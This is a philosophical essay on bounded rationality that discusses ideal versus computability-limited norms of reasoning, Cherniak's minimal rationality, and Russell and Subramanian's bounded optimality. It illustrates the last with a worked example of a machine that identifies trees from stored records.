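The proposal classifies most of Carr's examples well, but the limb example is a problem for it. If brain damage has permanently removed a patient's ability to recognise her arm, that looks like a stable fact about her architecture, so the proposal seems to imply that her delusion isn't irrational. Thorstad could accept this result, since he holds that what is rational for someone depends on her abilities and on what she must give up to use them. He compares a person who can think for longer with one who can afford champagne instead of water. But Carr could then reply that people don't ordinarily use the word "irrational" this way.

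Thorstad also proposes an alternative to the standard picture of rationality, which, according to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)*, part of a series about his book, requires the same thing of toddlers and toads. He recommends studying *heuristics*, rules that use only part of the evidence or draw only some of the available inferences. They often give fairly accurate answers for little effort, and a person may be unable to carry out anything more complicated. In some environments they would do better than complex methods even for a reasoner without human limits, because a complex method can fit accidental features of a small sample and then mispredict new cases.

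The two projects may answer different questions, one about perfect reasoners and the other about us. Thorstad allows for this possibility, though he leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which depends partly on cognitive limits. Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, also sketches how critics of ideal theory could oppose it more strongly.

### A limit that everyone shares

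Lopez-Wild agrees partly with each side. Ideal theory is general, but he objects that it puts a careful planner in the same class as someone who decides by reading tea leaves, since both fall short of the ideal. Thorstad's theory respects what people can do, but under it the answer to almost every question about what rationality requires is "it depends on your abilities". Lopez-Wild proposes that norms of rationality take only one limit into account, the limit of what can be computed. The resulting norms are the same for every reasoner no more powerful than a Turing machine, which he says includes himself, his computer and his dog.

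A defender of ideal theories will ask why the limits of computation excuse a reasoner if a bad memory doesn't. One answer is that anything any physical reasoner can calculate is computable, whereas the amount of memory varies from one reasoner to another. This difference matters because every physical reasoner also has a finite memory, so it isn't enough that everyone is limited in some way. The boundary of the computable also isn't an accident of how Turing designed his machines, since many different definitions of an algorithm pick out the same computable functions.

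This makes computability a natural boundary, but it need not separate the limits that excuse a reasoner from those that count as failings. The ideal theorist can accept every theorem about computable reasoners and say that the theorems describe how far such reasoners must fall short of the ideal. Lopez-Wild needs the first premise to get from the theorems to a conclusion about norms, and Carr has explained how she would resist that premise.

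The proposal is also better at removing norms than at establishing them. Lopez-Wild concludes from his theorem about additivity that limited reasoners should have countably additive probabilities, since they should have coherent ones. But by his own principle, they should have coherent probabilities only if they can, and in arithmetic they can't. His complaint about the tea leaves also applies to the computable norms. The careful planner won't satisfy them either, so we still need some way to rank people who fall short.

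Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, tries to offer more positive guidance by using algorithmic randomness to develop a method for choosing a prior. He proves that an algorithm could carry out the method in principle and that the resulting priors merge well. The first result answers the complaint that nobody could follow the method even with unlimited time, but it doesn't show that anybody could follow it in practice.

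### Computable but out of reach

A theorist of bounded rationality would object that a norm can be computable in principle and still take too long to follow. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak imagined using a truth table to check a person's beliefs for consistency, with a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after twenty billion years, the computer would not have finished the table for 138 logically independent beliefs, which has about 3 × 10⁴¹ rows. There are better methods than truth tables, but probably none that is fast in every case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists have rejected full consistency as a norm for humans because a complete check is impossible.

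Cherniak proposed a weaker norm. A minimally rational person must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate to her goals, and must remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. A person can satisfy this norm, and it still excludes someone who draws no conclusions. But "some" is vague, and Carr's objection that the threshold could be set elsewhere will apply to any attempt to say how many inferences are enough.

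Scott Aaronson argued in a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that the amount of work a problem takes often matters more than whether it is computable. He asked what we mean when we say that we know a certain enormous prime. A computer could find the next prime after it by testing one number after another, so we could claim to know that one too. Both primes are computable, but we have a provably fast method for writing out the first and none for finding the second.

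Perhaps we should require only what an algorithm can do in polynomial time. This boundary is also fairly natural, because it stays the same across ordinary computer designs. But it limits how the work grows as problems get larger, not how much work any one problem takes. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, yet it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps when n is only 10. Any boundary that fits a particular person will have to depend on her speed and memory, so it won't be the same for everyone.

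The same gap affects the advice to keep an open mind by giving no coherent hypothesis probability zero. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects that only a logically omniscient reasoner could feasibly follow it, because knowing which hypotheses are coherent can take more logical work than other reasoners can do. This objection is separate from the familiar problem of having infinitely many hypotheses. On a common view, humility involves appreciating one's own limits, so it would be odd to model it with a rule that only someone without those limits could follow.

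### Judging the program instead of the belief

We could instead stop asking whether each belief matches an ideal and ask whether the reasoner is running a good program. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this idea a precise form, called *bounded optimality*. Let M be a machine with a certain speed and memory, and let E be a probability distribution over the situations it will face. Let V(p, M, E) be the average score that M gets in those situations when it runs program p, according to some fixed scoring rule. Then p is bounded-optimal for M in E if

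V(p, M, E) ≥ V(q, M, E) for every program q that M can run.

The ideal reasoner maximises the same average score over all possible behaviours, whether or not any program produces them. By definition, a bounded-optimal program is one its machine can run, and it only has to score as well as the machine's other programs. Delays and other drawbacks lower the score, so a program that reaches a perfect answer too late may score below a crude program that answers sooner.

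The following example, adapted from Thorstad's case of someone identifying a distant tree, shows how such a program can break an ideal norm. Suppose a machine has stored 1,000 records of similar trees. In half of its problems, 70 per cent of the records are of pines and 30 per cent are of birches. In the other half the proportions are reversed. The tree in view has a probability of 0.7 of being the kind that is more common in the records. The machine scores 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.03 for each record it reads. Its program draws some records at random and names the kind that appears most often among them.

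| Records read | Chance of a correct answer | Average score after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | −29.300 |

After reading one record, the machine names the more common kind with probability 0.7, so its chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reading more records makes it more accurate, but the gain is too small to justify the extra reading, even if the program can stop as soon as further records couldn't change its answer. The best program therefore reads one record and answers with the kind it finds.

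This program breaks the norm that a reasoner should use all her evidence. It also breaks the norm that she should name the kind her evidence makes more probable, because it names the other kind 30 per cent of the time. Psychologists have often observed this pattern in people, who tend to choose answers in proportion to their probabilities. Thorstad notes that we should expect the pattern from a good program when each look at the evidence takes a lot of computation, although it has usually looked like a sign of irrationality.

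It also counts against setting the ideal at the best that humans could achieve, an older tradition that Pasnau (2013) revives in *Epistemology Idealized*. Thorstad points out that people can survey most of what they remember if they take the trouble, so on this view the ideal might be to read nearly every record. Reading only one record would then be about as far from the ideal as possible, even though it is the best policy once we account for the effort of reading.

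We could call the 30 per cent of answers that go against the evidence rational because a rational process produced them, or we could say that the process is rational but the resulting beliefs are not. Thorstad adopts the second reading for the sake of argument. He can then grant that the ideal norm correctly describes the belief while denying that this is the most important thing to say about the person. On that reading, judging programs doesn't refute the ideal norms for beliefs.

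### Costs, limits and the search for the best program

Psychologists and philosophers have used the same idea to explain human thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) call a mental strategy *resource-rational* if, of all the strategies a brain can carry out, it best balances the expected benefit of its results against the computational resources it is expected to use. Thomas Icard (2018) asks when it is still rational to be at least approximately Bayesian once the resources used in computation are counted. On this approach, we have to work out whether a given machine should be Bayesian instead of assuming it.

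Earlier models of this kind assumed as little as possible about people's limits. More recent ones include limits on memory, time and attention, and researchers look for other limits where the models fail to fit people's behavior. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends this practice in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*. If people systematically depart from what would be optimal, the discrepancy may reveal a previously unknown limit, which researchers can then add to the model.

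This is a reasonable way to study the mind, but it could make the norms too easy to satisfy. If we respond to every error by adding a new limit, everyone will count as doing the best she can. To call someone rational on these grounds, we need evidence for the limit other than the error it is supposed to excuse.

Bounded optimality also depends on E, the distribution over situations. If pines were always more common, the best program would say "pine" without reading anything. Someone therefore has to decide which situations to expect and how much weight to give them, which is much the same task as choosing a prior. We also have to calculate the averages correctly to find the best program, so the ideal rules of probability still apply to the comparison of programs.

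Comparing programs can itself take far too much computation. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and a machine that tried to test them all would never start its task. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses the resulting regress, in which a reasoner who must decide how to decide must also decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Bounded optimality stops the regress by evaluating the program regardless of whether the machine could have found it. A designer or natural selection may have done some of the searching in advance.

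But the ambiguity in "can" arises again here. A machine can run its best program in the same sense that someone who doesn't know the combination can open a safe. If "ought implies can" requires that a reasoner be able to find out what to do, bounded optimality will often violate it too.

Russell and Subramanian made the standard easier to meet by allowing a fixed speedup. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that, on every sufficiently hard problem, the program running on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any program on the original machine.

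For example, suppose a machine has to give its best answer at an unknown deadline, but its method only works if the running time is set in advance. The machine can run the method for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the result of the last run it finished. On a machine four times as fast, that run always has at least as many steps as the original machine could have completed by the deadline. The designer therefore doesn't have to know the deadline, although she still needs a good method for each length of run.
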